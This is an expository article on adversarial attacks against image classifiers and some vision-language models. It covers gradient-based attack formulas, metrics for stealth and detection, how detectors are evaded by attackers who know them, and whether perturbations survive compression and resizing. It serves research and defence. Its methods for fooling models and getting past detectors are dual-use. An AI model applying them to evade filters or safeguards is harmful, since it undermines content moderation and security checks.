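# Evasiveness, preprocessing-robustness and transferability of adversarial attacks

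## Adversarial examples and three questions to ask of an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, although a person would still read it correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, which starts with a photograph of a panda that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. Moving every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, made GoogLeNet label the picture "gibbon", though the two versions look the same to a person.

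Researchers have studied how to evade learned classifiers since at least 2004, judging by the literature listed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often misled others, even those with a different design or different training data.

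Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who want a malware scanner to pass a malicious file, or an ad-blocker to let an advertisement through. They are less sure about the often-repeated example of the self-driving car, since few real attackers would profit from confusing one. Someone who uploads an altered picture to a website to get it past a content filter usually cannot inspect the filter's neural network, and cannot stop the website from shrinking and recompressing the file first, so an attack that works on the uploader's own computer may fail on the website.

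Researchers distinguish three properties of an attack. Evasiveness is success in fooling the model the attacker worked on without anyone noticing. Preprocessing-robustness is the altered input's tendency to keep working after it is blurred, compressed or resized on its way to the model. Transferability is its tendency to fool a different model. Most of the research on all three concerns image classifiers.

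### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The network's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability, and y is the true class. When f(x) is wrong, the probability the network gives it is its confidence in the wrong answer.

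The loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the network does on x. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over many examples. To do that, the software computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.

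An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image instead, written ∇ₓJ(x, y). This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. A single backward pass through the network yields all the entries, so finding the gradient takes little computation.

Researchers at first attributed the effect of such tiny changes to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient. If a unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01,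 changing one value moves the sum by an average of 0.00007, but changing all of them moves it by nearly 19. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that real networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

### How large a change counts as small

Without some limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini and colleagues accordingly define an adversarial example by two conditions: the model misclassifies x', and the distance D(x, x') is at most ε. That ε is the perturbation budget, and the difference δ = x' − x is the perturbation. For pictures, D is nearly always one of the three distances that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out:

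- L₀ counts how many pixels differ.
- L₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

The L₀, L₂ and L∞ norms can rank the same two alterations in opposite ways. In a 28-by-28-pixel grey picture of a handwritten digit, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L₀ of 784, an L₂ of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. A budget therefore means little without its norm and scale. Studies of transfer commonly use an L∞ budget of 16/255, which lets no value move by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this budget in its review and benchmark.

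The norms approximate human visual perception, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches it perfectly. In other fields, they may be the wrong constraint. For a malware author, the number of changed bytes doesn't matter as long as the program still does its damage.

Papers also differ on whether the model must have classified the original x correctly. This matters because a classifier with 80% accuracy already misclassifies a fifth of its images, and if a paper doesn't require correct classification, an attacker can count those images as successes without changing them.

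### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so that f(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and needs f(x') = t. This is harder, but an attacker who can do it can also solve the untargeted task by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. The distinction matters more when some classes are similar. With ten very different classes, any error is a gross one, but ImageNet has a thousand classes, including many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed for another.

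Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model under attack. The source model is the one the attacker uses to compute x', and the victim model is the one that receives it. In the white-box setting, the two are the same, and the attacker has full access to the design, weights and gradients. In the transfer setting, the attacker has full access to the source model but none to the victim while computing the attack. Wang and colleagues divide the attacks between these two settings by whether the victim returns scores or only a label for each query. An attacker who can query the victim may also train an imitation of it to use as the source model.

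### The three tests in one notation

Suppose the attacker starts from a picture x of true class y and computes x' on the source model f. There are then three separate things to check:

- Is f(x') wrong?
- Is f(T(x')) wrong, where T is some transformation of the picture?
- Is g(x') wrong, where g is another model?

"Wrong" means different from y in an untargeted attack and equal to t in a targeted one. The first test is the main requirement for evasiveness, which also requires that neither a person nor an automatic detector notices the change. The second test is preprocessing-robustness and the third is transferability.

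T can be almost any transformation. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), it is printing the picture and photographing the print from some distance and angle. Elsewhere it may be a slight blur, JPEG compression or resizing. In practice, an attack may face more than one of the tests at once. For example, a picture uploaded to a website is both transformed and classified by another model, so the output is g(T(x')).

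### How the attacks compute x'

Most attacks search either for the input with the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget or for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the simplest attack of the fixed-budget kind. It takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. For a targeted attack, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the step as x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), which moves x in the direction that reduces the loss for the target class t. FGSM is designed for speed. It relies on the gradient at x staying accurate across the whole step, which may not be true in a nonlinear network.

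Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), often called the basic iterative method (BIM), deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. With N steps, each has length α = ε/N, and after each step the attacker clips any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) adds a targeted version, in which t is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original picture, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop, but it usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may restart it several times.

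Momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) adds a memory of earlier gradients. At each step the attacker computes

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + ∇ₓJ(x'ₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x'ₖ, y)‖₁

and then moves by α · sign(mₖ₊₁). The division scales each new gradient to the same total size, and μ sets how quickly old ones fade. A direction that keeps recurring builds up, while one that flips back and forth cancels out. The purpose is a steadier path, and Wang and colleagues class it among the methods that researchers designed to improve transfer.

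DeepFool is an untargeted, smallest-change attack. If a classifier were linear, a flat boundary would separate each pair of classes, and the shortest route from x to the nearest boundary would have an exact formula. For two classes and a score w·x + b, that route runs along w and has length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, steps towards the boundary of this linear approximation, and repeats until the original network's predicted class changes.

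The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a small change but puts the misclassification into the quantity that the attacker minimises. In its L₂ form, with Zᵢ for the logit of class i, that quantity is

‖x' − x‖₂² + c · max( max{Zᵢ(x') : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x'), −κ )

The difference inside the bracket is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero at a tie and negative once t is ahead. With κ = 0, increasing t's lead beyond a tie does not lower the loss, so the search then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the loss keeps falling until t leads by κ logits, which usually makes the perturbation more visible. Because softmax is exponential, a lead of 5 means that the network gives t about 148 times the probability of the runner-up. κ therefore controls how confidently the network predicts t, and Carlini and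 Wagner proposed raising it to make examples for a transfer test. The constant c balances the two terms, and they search for the smallest c with which the attack still succeeds.

OptMargin, which Warren He, Bo Li and Dawn Song introduced in 2018, modifies this scheme to evade a defence that takes a vote among random points near the input. The model must misclassify both x' and a set of points at a fixed distance from it in random directions. x' should then lie far enough inside the region of a wrong class that a small random shift will not return it to the correct class.

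A universal perturbation is a single δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) on most pictures x. To build one, the attacker goes through a collection of pictures. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the model on a picture, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then trims the total back to the budget. The attacker can then attack a new picture just by adding δ to it.

Generator-based attacks also move the computation into training. The attacker trains a second network to output adversarial examples, or perturbations to add, that raise the source model's loss. The trained generator then makes an example for a new picture in one forward pass, without computing a gradient.

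### Why one success rate cannot rank attacks

Ling, Ji and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2019) asked which attacks are "more evasive, preprocessing-proof, or transferable" when they introduced *DEEPSEC*, a platform for running attacks and defences through a common interface. Their results should be interpreted with some caution because Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found errors in several of the implementations, but the question does not depend on those results.

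Papers on attacks often lead with a single success rate, which in a white-box study depends only on f(x'). That is too little, because knowing that f(x') is wrong does not establish whether f(T(x')) or g(x') is wrong too. The formulas above all use the source model f, but none of them includes T or g. MI-FGSM and OptMargin change the search in ways that might help with the other two tests, but neither calculation checks a particular compression or a particular second network. Other attacks do include these, for instance by transforming the picture before each gradient computation or by attacking several source models together.

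Suppose two attacks are run on the same 100 pictures, all of which the source model and a second network classify correctly beforehand. Attack A fools the source model on all 100, but only 15 of them still work after JPEG compression, and 10 fool the second network. Attack B fools the source model on only 70, but 60 of those survive compression and 45 fool the second network. Attack A is better for somebody who can feed files straight into the source model. Attack B is probably better for the person with the website, even though its success rate on the source model is 70% rather than 100%.

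Even within one test, the rate depends on the denominator. Attack B's 60 survivors are 60% of all the pictures and 86% of those that fooled the source model. If compression alone makes the network misclassify the unaltered picture x, or if g already misclassified x, then a wrong answer on the altered version is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

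## Evasiveness: fooling the attacked model and escaping notice

The meaning of "evasion" has shifted. Battista Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), used it for attacks on a trained model, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. In that sense, FGSM with a huge budget is an evasion attack even if it covers the picture in visible noise. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), use "evasive" for adversarial examples built to get past an automatic detector. Ling and colleagues ask in DEEPSEC which attacks are "more evasive", but they have no metric by that name and group their metrics under misclassification, imperceptibility and robustness.

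Fooling the source model, escaping human notice and escaping detectors need to be measured separately, because a setting that helps with one can hurt another. For example, a higher κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack raises the confidence of the misclassification but usually makes the perturbation more visible.

### How often the model errs, and how firmly

Over N pictures, the misclassification rate is

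MR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. On an undefended network, iterated white-box attacks often reach 100% or close to it, so the rate soon stops separating them. It also counts a narrow error and a firm one alike.

Two averages over the n successful examples fill that gap. With pₖ(x) for the probability that the network gives to class k, they are

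Average confidence in the wrong class = (1/n) · Σᵢ p_f(x'ᵢ)(x'ᵢ)

Average confidence in the true class = (1/n) · Σᵢ p_yᵢ(x'ᵢ)

Suppose a network classifies two altered images of a panda as "gibbon", each with 52% confidence. It gives "panda" 47% for the first image and 1% for the second, with the rest spread over hundreds of other classes. A slight disturbance could restore the right answer for the first image, but probably not for the second. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so it tends to produce examples like the first.

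Both averages leave out failed attacks, so an attack that fools the network on only five easy pictures out of 100 can have a higher average confidence than one that fools it on all 100. Neither average means much without the misclassification rate. Comparisons between networks are also unreliable, because some networks give extreme probabilities to nearly every input.

### Putting a number on visibility

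The simplest measure of visibility divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the picture:

Normalised distortion = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ

With the L₂ norm, the division makes a given change count more in a dark picture than in a bright one. However, the normalised distortion does not depend on where the changes fall. It would stay the same if an attacker moved the noise from clear sky, where it stands out, to gravel, where it disappears.

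The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures window by window. Write μ and μ' for a window's mean brightness before and after the attack, σ² and σ'² for its variance, σₓₓ' for the covariance between the two versions, and c₁ and c₂ for small constants that prevent division by zero. Then

SSIM = (2μμ' + c₁)(2σₓₓ' + c₂) / ((μ² + μ'² + c₁)(σ² + σ'² + c₂))

A picture's score is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1. Suppose an attacker moves every value up or down at random by 16/255. In a window of blank sky, where σ² is 0, SSIM falls to about 0.19 with the usual c₂ of 0.0009. In a window of gravel with a standard deviation of 0.2, it stays at about 0.95. This is closer to human judgement than any Lp norm, which is the same in both windows. However, many SSIM implementations discard colour, and shifting a whole picture sideways by a pixel or two lowers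 the score although hardly anyone would notice. Smooth changes may barely lower it even when they are large.

Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD), another of DEEPSEC's metrics, applies the idea of sky and gravel to single pixels:

PSD = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |δᵢⱼ| / sd(Rᵢⱼ)

Here δᵢⱼ is the change to pixel j of image i, and sd(Rᵢⱼ) is the standard deviation of the small square around that pixel, so a change in a smooth area raises the score more. PSD is a sum over pixels, so it grows with image size, and values from different datasets are not comparable. A perfectly flat square has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula needs an added constant to avoid division by zero. PSD also treats each pixel separately, so scattered specks and a recognisable shape can get the same score.

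Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) uses a trained neural network for the comparison. The network processes both pictures, and LPIPS adds up the differences between its internal activations:

LPIPS = Σₗ meanₕ,w ‖vₗ ⊙ (aₗₕw − a'ₗₕw)‖₂²

Here a and a' are the normalised activations in layer l at position (h, w), and ⊙ multiplies them channel by channel with the weights vₗ. The weights are fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original. LPIPS picks up many distortions that SSIM and the norms handle badly. However, its network is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a perturbation that disrupts the network's features can raise LPIPS without looking any worse to a person.

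### Equal budgets, unequal pictures

Studies of transfer usually fix one L∞ budget and treat every attack inside it as equally hard to see. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, checked whether that is reasonable. They ran plain PGD and 23 attacks designed for transfer on ImageNet pictures, all with a budget of 16/255, and compared the results on five image metrics. Two of these were SSIM and LPIPS. The others were:

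- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(max(x)² / MSE) in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared change per value.
- ΔE, a colour difference from a standard formula that its designers fitted to human colour vision.
- Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the whole set of clean pictures with the whole set of altered ones, using the means and covariances of their features in an Inception network.

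Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for the rest. Seven of the 24 attacks scored as follows:

| Attack | How it works | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | plain iterated gradient steps | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI | random resizing and padding before each gradient | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| MI | momentum, as in MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
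| FIA | disrupts the features that matter most inside the source model | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| RFA | source model hardened by training on adversarial examples | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| BIA | generator | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230.5 |
| CDA | generator | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

PGD has the best PSNR, ΔE, LPIPS and FID scores of all 24 attacks. On SSIM, only the two variants of RFA beat it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to RFA's smooth perturbations, which change the picture considerably but leave its structure mostly intact. RFA's poor PSNR and ΔE scores are consistent with this explanation. The pattern is nearly the same when the budget is halved to 8/255, although one RFA variant also slightly beats PGD on FID (14.8 against 15.2).

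The PSNR column helps explain why attacks with the same budget produce such different images. An attack that moved every value by the full 16 steps would have a PSNR of about 24.1. CDA and MI are close to that, while PGD's 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps. The attacks differ in how many values they push all the way to the limit. Momentum probably contributes to MI's low PSNR, because it keeps moving a pixel in one direction where PGD would have stepped back.

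Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth "may be at odds with transferability". The generator-based attacks support this, since several transfer best and are also the most visible. But the trade-off is not strict. DI is almost level with PGD on every metric except FID, and it transfers much better. MI is more visible than DI on four of the five metrics and transfers less well. A transfer attack therefore doesn't have to be much more visible than PGD, though nearly all of the tested ones are at least slightly more visible.

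FID calls for particular caution because transfer attacks disrupt the features that image networks share, and FID is computed from such features. Part of the apparent link between visibility and transfer may therefore come from the metric itself. CDA's score is also hard to trust. It is nearly five times the next highest, but at half the budget it drops to 75.6, well below the 146.5 of GAPF, another generator-based attack.

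Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an attack leaves a recognisable signature. They altered 500 pictures with each of the 24 attacks, trained a ResNet-18 network on 400 altered pictures per attack to identify the attack used, and tested it on the remaining 100. It was right 60.43% of the time, against about 4% for guessing. It identified the generator-based attacks perfectly and was least accurate on attacks that, like DI, transform the picture before each gradient is computed. Accuracy rose to 75.61% when the network only had to identify the family of attack, partly because there are fewer families to choose from.

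A second classifier, given only the five classes that the fooled model ranked highest, identified the correct attack 18.5% of the time. Some attacks are easier to recognise than this average suggests. For example, the fooled model labelled almost every picture altered by CDA "harp", and a website operator might well investigate a sudden rise in uploads with that label. The 24 classes that the classifiers chose from did not include unaltered pictures, so these accuracies show how easily the attacks can be told apart, not how easily a detector could separate altered pictures from clean ones.

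### What people notice

In Zhao and colleagues' user study, ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged 3,000 pairs of altered pictures. For each pair, they chose the picture with the higher visual quality or said the two were similar. The generator-based attacks ranked lowest, consistent with the image metrics. Because both pictures in every pair were altered, the study compares the attacks with each other but doesn't measure how often a person would notice anything wrong with a single picture.

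*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces an attack on vision-language models called M-Attack-V2, includes a smaller study of how visible such attacks are. Ten people each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The experimenters told them that exactly half of the pictures were altered and had them choose 20, when in fact all 40 were altered. Participants chose 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and only about 30% from each of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. These differences are good evidence that the L∞ budget doesn't determine how visible an attack is. But the percentages don't measure how often people notice each attack, because having to choose 20 of the 40 pictures forced the four figures to average about 50%, however well the attacks were hidden.

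The same paper's other test is easier to interpret because it mixed 25 pictures altered by M-Attack-V2 with 25 clean ones. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, participants labelled 42% of the altered pictures as perturbed, compared with 27.4% at 8/255. Ordinary viewers would probably notice the attack less often, since they aren't looking for tampering as the participants were.

Detection rates in human studies can depend heavily on the answers participants can choose from. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people with a machine-learning background an altered picture beside its clean original and asked whether the left one, the right one, both or neither was adversarial. The attacks changed only a patch of the picture. Participants correctly identified the altered picture in 4.2% of pairs for IAP, the paper's own attack, and in 94.5% for the rival attack MPGD. If they had been forced to choose left or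 right, guessing alone would have put IAP's rate near 50%, so 4.2% in this study and 50% in a forced-choice study could describe equally invisible attacks.

*SCOOTER* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale, from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). Each participant rates 106 pictures, both real and adversarial, with checks to catch those who click without looking. SCOOTER is for attacks with no Lp budget, such as recolouring a whole picture, for which the norms are of little help. For ordinary budgets, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) has a useful design, in which 330 participants judged pictures in their clean form and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Including clean versions lets an experimenter subtract the false alarms, which matters because a suspicious participant may call half of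 the untouched pictures altered.

### Why undetectability depends on the detector

An automatic detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that the input looks more suspicious. Researchers usually summarise its performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean input:

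AUC = P( s(x') > s(x) ) + ½ · P( s(x') = s(x) )

An attacker wants the detector to have a low AUC. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and one that scores at random has 50%. A detector with an AUC below 50% typically rates clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

Ling and colleagues ran several detectors against the attacks in DEEPSEC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, whether PGD or DeepFool was easier to detect depended on the detector. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) had an AUC of 100.0% on PGD and 64.0% on DeepFool, while feature squeezing had an AUC of 16.5% on PGD and 86.3% on DeepFool.

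The likely reason is what the two detectors compute. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the picture and on simplified copies of it, for example with fewer brightness levels or slight smoothing, and measures how much the probabilities change. A DeepFool example sits just past the decision boundary, so simplifying it often restores the correct class and changes the probabilities a lot. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the class has changed, which puts its examples deep inside the wrong region. Simplifying them hardly changes the probabilities, and may change them less than it does for many clean pictures, which would explain an AUC below 50%.

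Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data around a picture fill, using the distances to its nearest neighbours in the network's internal activations. Adversarial examples tend to have higher LID than clean pictures. PGD probably moves the activations far from those of clean pictures, while DeepFool's smaller changes leave them closer.

A defender can't simply invert the feature-squeezing score, because that would lower the AUC on DeepFool to 13.7%, even though it would raise the AUC on PGD to 83.5%. A defender could flag both unusually large and unusually small changes in the probabilities, but this would also flag more clean images.

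AUC is also limited because it averages over every possible threshold, while a working detector has to use one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold so that about 2% of clean images trigger a false alarm, then counts how many adversarial images the detector catches. Even a 2% false-alarm rate may be too high where attacks are rare. If one in a thousand images uploaded to a website is adversarial, a detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises about 20 false alarms for each adversarial image. Half of the paper's test set is adversarial, so the detector's precision would be much lower on such a website.

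### Attackers who know about the detector

DEEPSEC's detector scores all come from attacks on undefended models. Carlini objects that this tests every defence "obliviously", since the attacker made no attempt to avoid the detector. The AUCs measure how well the detectors catch PGD and DeepFool in their published form, but not how well they would catch attacks designed to evade them.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, taken from seven papers, against up to three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector was there. The second knew how the detector had been trained but had no access to the trained detector or its exact training data. The third knew everything about the detector, including its weights. Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed even when the attacker was unaware of them. All ten failed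 when the attacker knew everything. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten, by Gong and colleagues, shows how such an attack works. It is a separate network that outputs a positive number Z_D(x) for inputs it considers adversarial and a negative number for inputs it considers natural. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against unaware attackers. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class, N + 1, meaning "adversarial":

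G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for i ≤ N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

When Z_D(x) is positive, the extra class has the highest score, and when it is negative, the classifier's top class does. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G, aimed at a wrong digit, therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector together. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L₂ size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

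The detector did even worse on CIFAR-10, where its designers had not claimed it would work. To catch 70% of the examples from an attacker unaware of it, the detector had to wrongly flag 40% of clean pictures, and evading it completely increased the perturbation by less than 5%. Across all ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures still looked the same as the originals to a person. They also warn that the most obvious way of adding the detector to the attack's loss often fails, so an experimenter who tries only that will greatly overestimate the detector.

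Recent papers on detection commonly consider attackers who know about the detector. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both networks. The attacker then searches, within an L∞ budget, for changes that maximise the classification loss minus the detector's statistic. *Learning to Verify* (2026) starts with examples made by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and refines them with PGD steps that take the detector into account. It also recommends that evaluators attack each detector directly, include attacks absent from its training, check that examples stay within the budget and report the attack's success.

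*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on PGD examples also worked well on four other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner and MI-FGSM. This suggests that the detector had learned more than the peculiarities of PGD. However, none of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector, so the paper separately tests an attacker who knows about it.

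A detector can also depend on the model it protects. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that many detectors use a particular network's internal activations, and that replacing the network may change the number and distribution of those activations. A detector that uses only the picture avoids this problem. *FeatureLens* (2025), for instance, reduces each picture to 51 numbers describing its frequencies, gradients, edges and textures, and trains a small classifier on them.

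An informed attacker has to use one perturbation budget both to fool the classifier and to avoid the detector, so separate success rates for the two can mislead. Only pictures that do both are useful to the attacker. If 90 of 100 altered pictures fool the classifier and 60 of the 100 escape the detector, between 50 and 60 do both. If 60 fool the classifier and 60 escape the detector, the number that do both could be as low as 20.

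## Preprocessing-robustness: surviving blur, compression, resizing and purification

An altered picture that fools a classifier and gets past its detector can still stop working when a website shrinks or recompresses it. To measure this, an experimenter takes the adversarial examples that fooled the source model f, applies a transformation T to each, and runs f again. The survival rate is the share that still work. With # for "number of", it is

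Survival rate = #{i : f(x'ᵢ) and f(T(x'ᵢ)) are both wrong} / #{i : f(x'ᵢ) is wrong}

### Survival, destruction and DEEPSEC's measures

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio count the failures instead. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they define the destruction rate as

d = Σ C(x, y) · (1 − C(x', y)) · C(T(x'), y) / Σ C(x, y) · (1 − C(x', y))

where C(x, y) is 1 if the model classifies x as y and 0 otherwise. The bottom sum counts the pictures that the model got right until the attack changed them. The top sum counts how many of those T returned to the true class.

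For an untargeted attack on these pictures, the survival rate is 1 − d. For a targeted attack it may be lower, because T can push a picture into a class that is neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a network classify it as a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the network classified 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else wrong and 2 as a turtle. The success rate was therefore 98% as an untargeted attack and 82% as a targeted one. For a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the rates were 90% and 59%.

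DEEPSEC has three measures of this kind. Ling and colleagues call one of them noise tolerance, and it is the average gap between the probabilities of the top two classes:

Noise tolerance = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ p_f(x'ᵢ)(x'ᵢ) − max{ pⱼ(x'ᵢ) : j ≠ f(x'ᵢ) } ]

The others are survival rates for particular transformations, with B for Gaussian blur and K for image compression:

Robustness to Gaussian blur = #{i : f(B(x'ᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

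Robustness to image compression = #{i : f(K(x'ᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

Like the confidence averages, both rates count only examples that had already fooled the network. If an attack fools it on 5 of 100 pictures and all 5 still fool it after compression, the survival rate is 100%. An attack that fools it on all 100 has a survival rate of 40% if 40 still fool it after compression. Multiplying the survival rate by the misclassification rate before compression gives the share of all pictures that still fool the network afterwards, which is 5% for the first attack and 40% for the second.

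Noise tolerance is measured without transforming the example, on the assumption that an example with a wider gap between its top two classes will withstand more disturbance. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found evidence against this assumption when they printed adversarial pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the network on the photographs. They tested randomly chosen pictures and, separately, only pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence. With a budget of 16/255, FGSM's destruction rate was 12.5% on the random pictures and 5.1% on the confidently misclassified ones, as the assumption implies. But the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method, and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the version that targets the least likely class.

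Each run used only about 100 pictures, so the percentages are rough, but each difference had the same direction at all four budgets tested. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks often reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed. If so, ranking attacks by noise tolerance may place iterated ones too high.

Errors that T causes by itself also inflate survival rates. In one run, photographing prints of non-adversarial pictures lowered the network's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.8%. Experimenters can avoid this inflation by excluding pictures for which f(T(x)) is already wrong. Targeted attacks are less affected because these errors rarely produce the attacker's chosen class. When Athalye and colleagues applied random rotations, rescalings and other changes to non-adversarial pictures, the network classified only 70.0% correctly but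 assigned the attacker's chosen class to just 0.01%.

### What each transformation does to a perturbation

How much of a perturbation survives a blur depends on its pattern as well as its size. In a ring of four pixels, each pixel has two neighbours. A blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour turns the perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0, 0, 0), because half of each pixel's value cancels against the quarters from its neighbours. The same blur only halves (1, 1, −1, −1), to (½, ½, −½, −½), although both perturbations have the same L₀, L₂ and L∞ size. On a larger ring, it multiplies a wave that repeats every p pixels by (1 + cos(2π/p))/2, so a wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 85% of its height.

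JPEG discards fine detail block by block. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually halves the colour resolution, and cuts each channel into squares of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each square as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine, and rounds each pattern's coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The steps are mostly larger for finer patterns because people see those less well. With the standard brightness table of the common libjpeg encoder, the step for the finest pattern is 20 at quality 90, 50 at quality 75 and 99 at quality 50, compared with 3, 8 and 16 for the flat pattern.

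If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every brightness value by 8 out of 255, each coefficient typically changes by about 8. In a smooth part of the picture, where the fine coefficients start near zero, compression at quality 50 rounds nearly all of them back to zero, but some of the changes to the coarse coefficients remain.

Shrinking an image replaces each group of pixels with a weighted average or, in the nearest-neighbour method, with a single pixel from the group. When an image shrinks from 1,024 pixels across to 224, the nearest-neighbour method keeps about 5% of the pixels and discards the rest, along with any changes the attacker made to them.

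Reducing the bit depth rounds each value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 brightness steps apart. If the original values are spread evenly, a change of 8 steps moves about 47% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by the full 17 steps. The rest round to the same level as before. The average change is still 8 steps, but it is concentrated in about half of the values.

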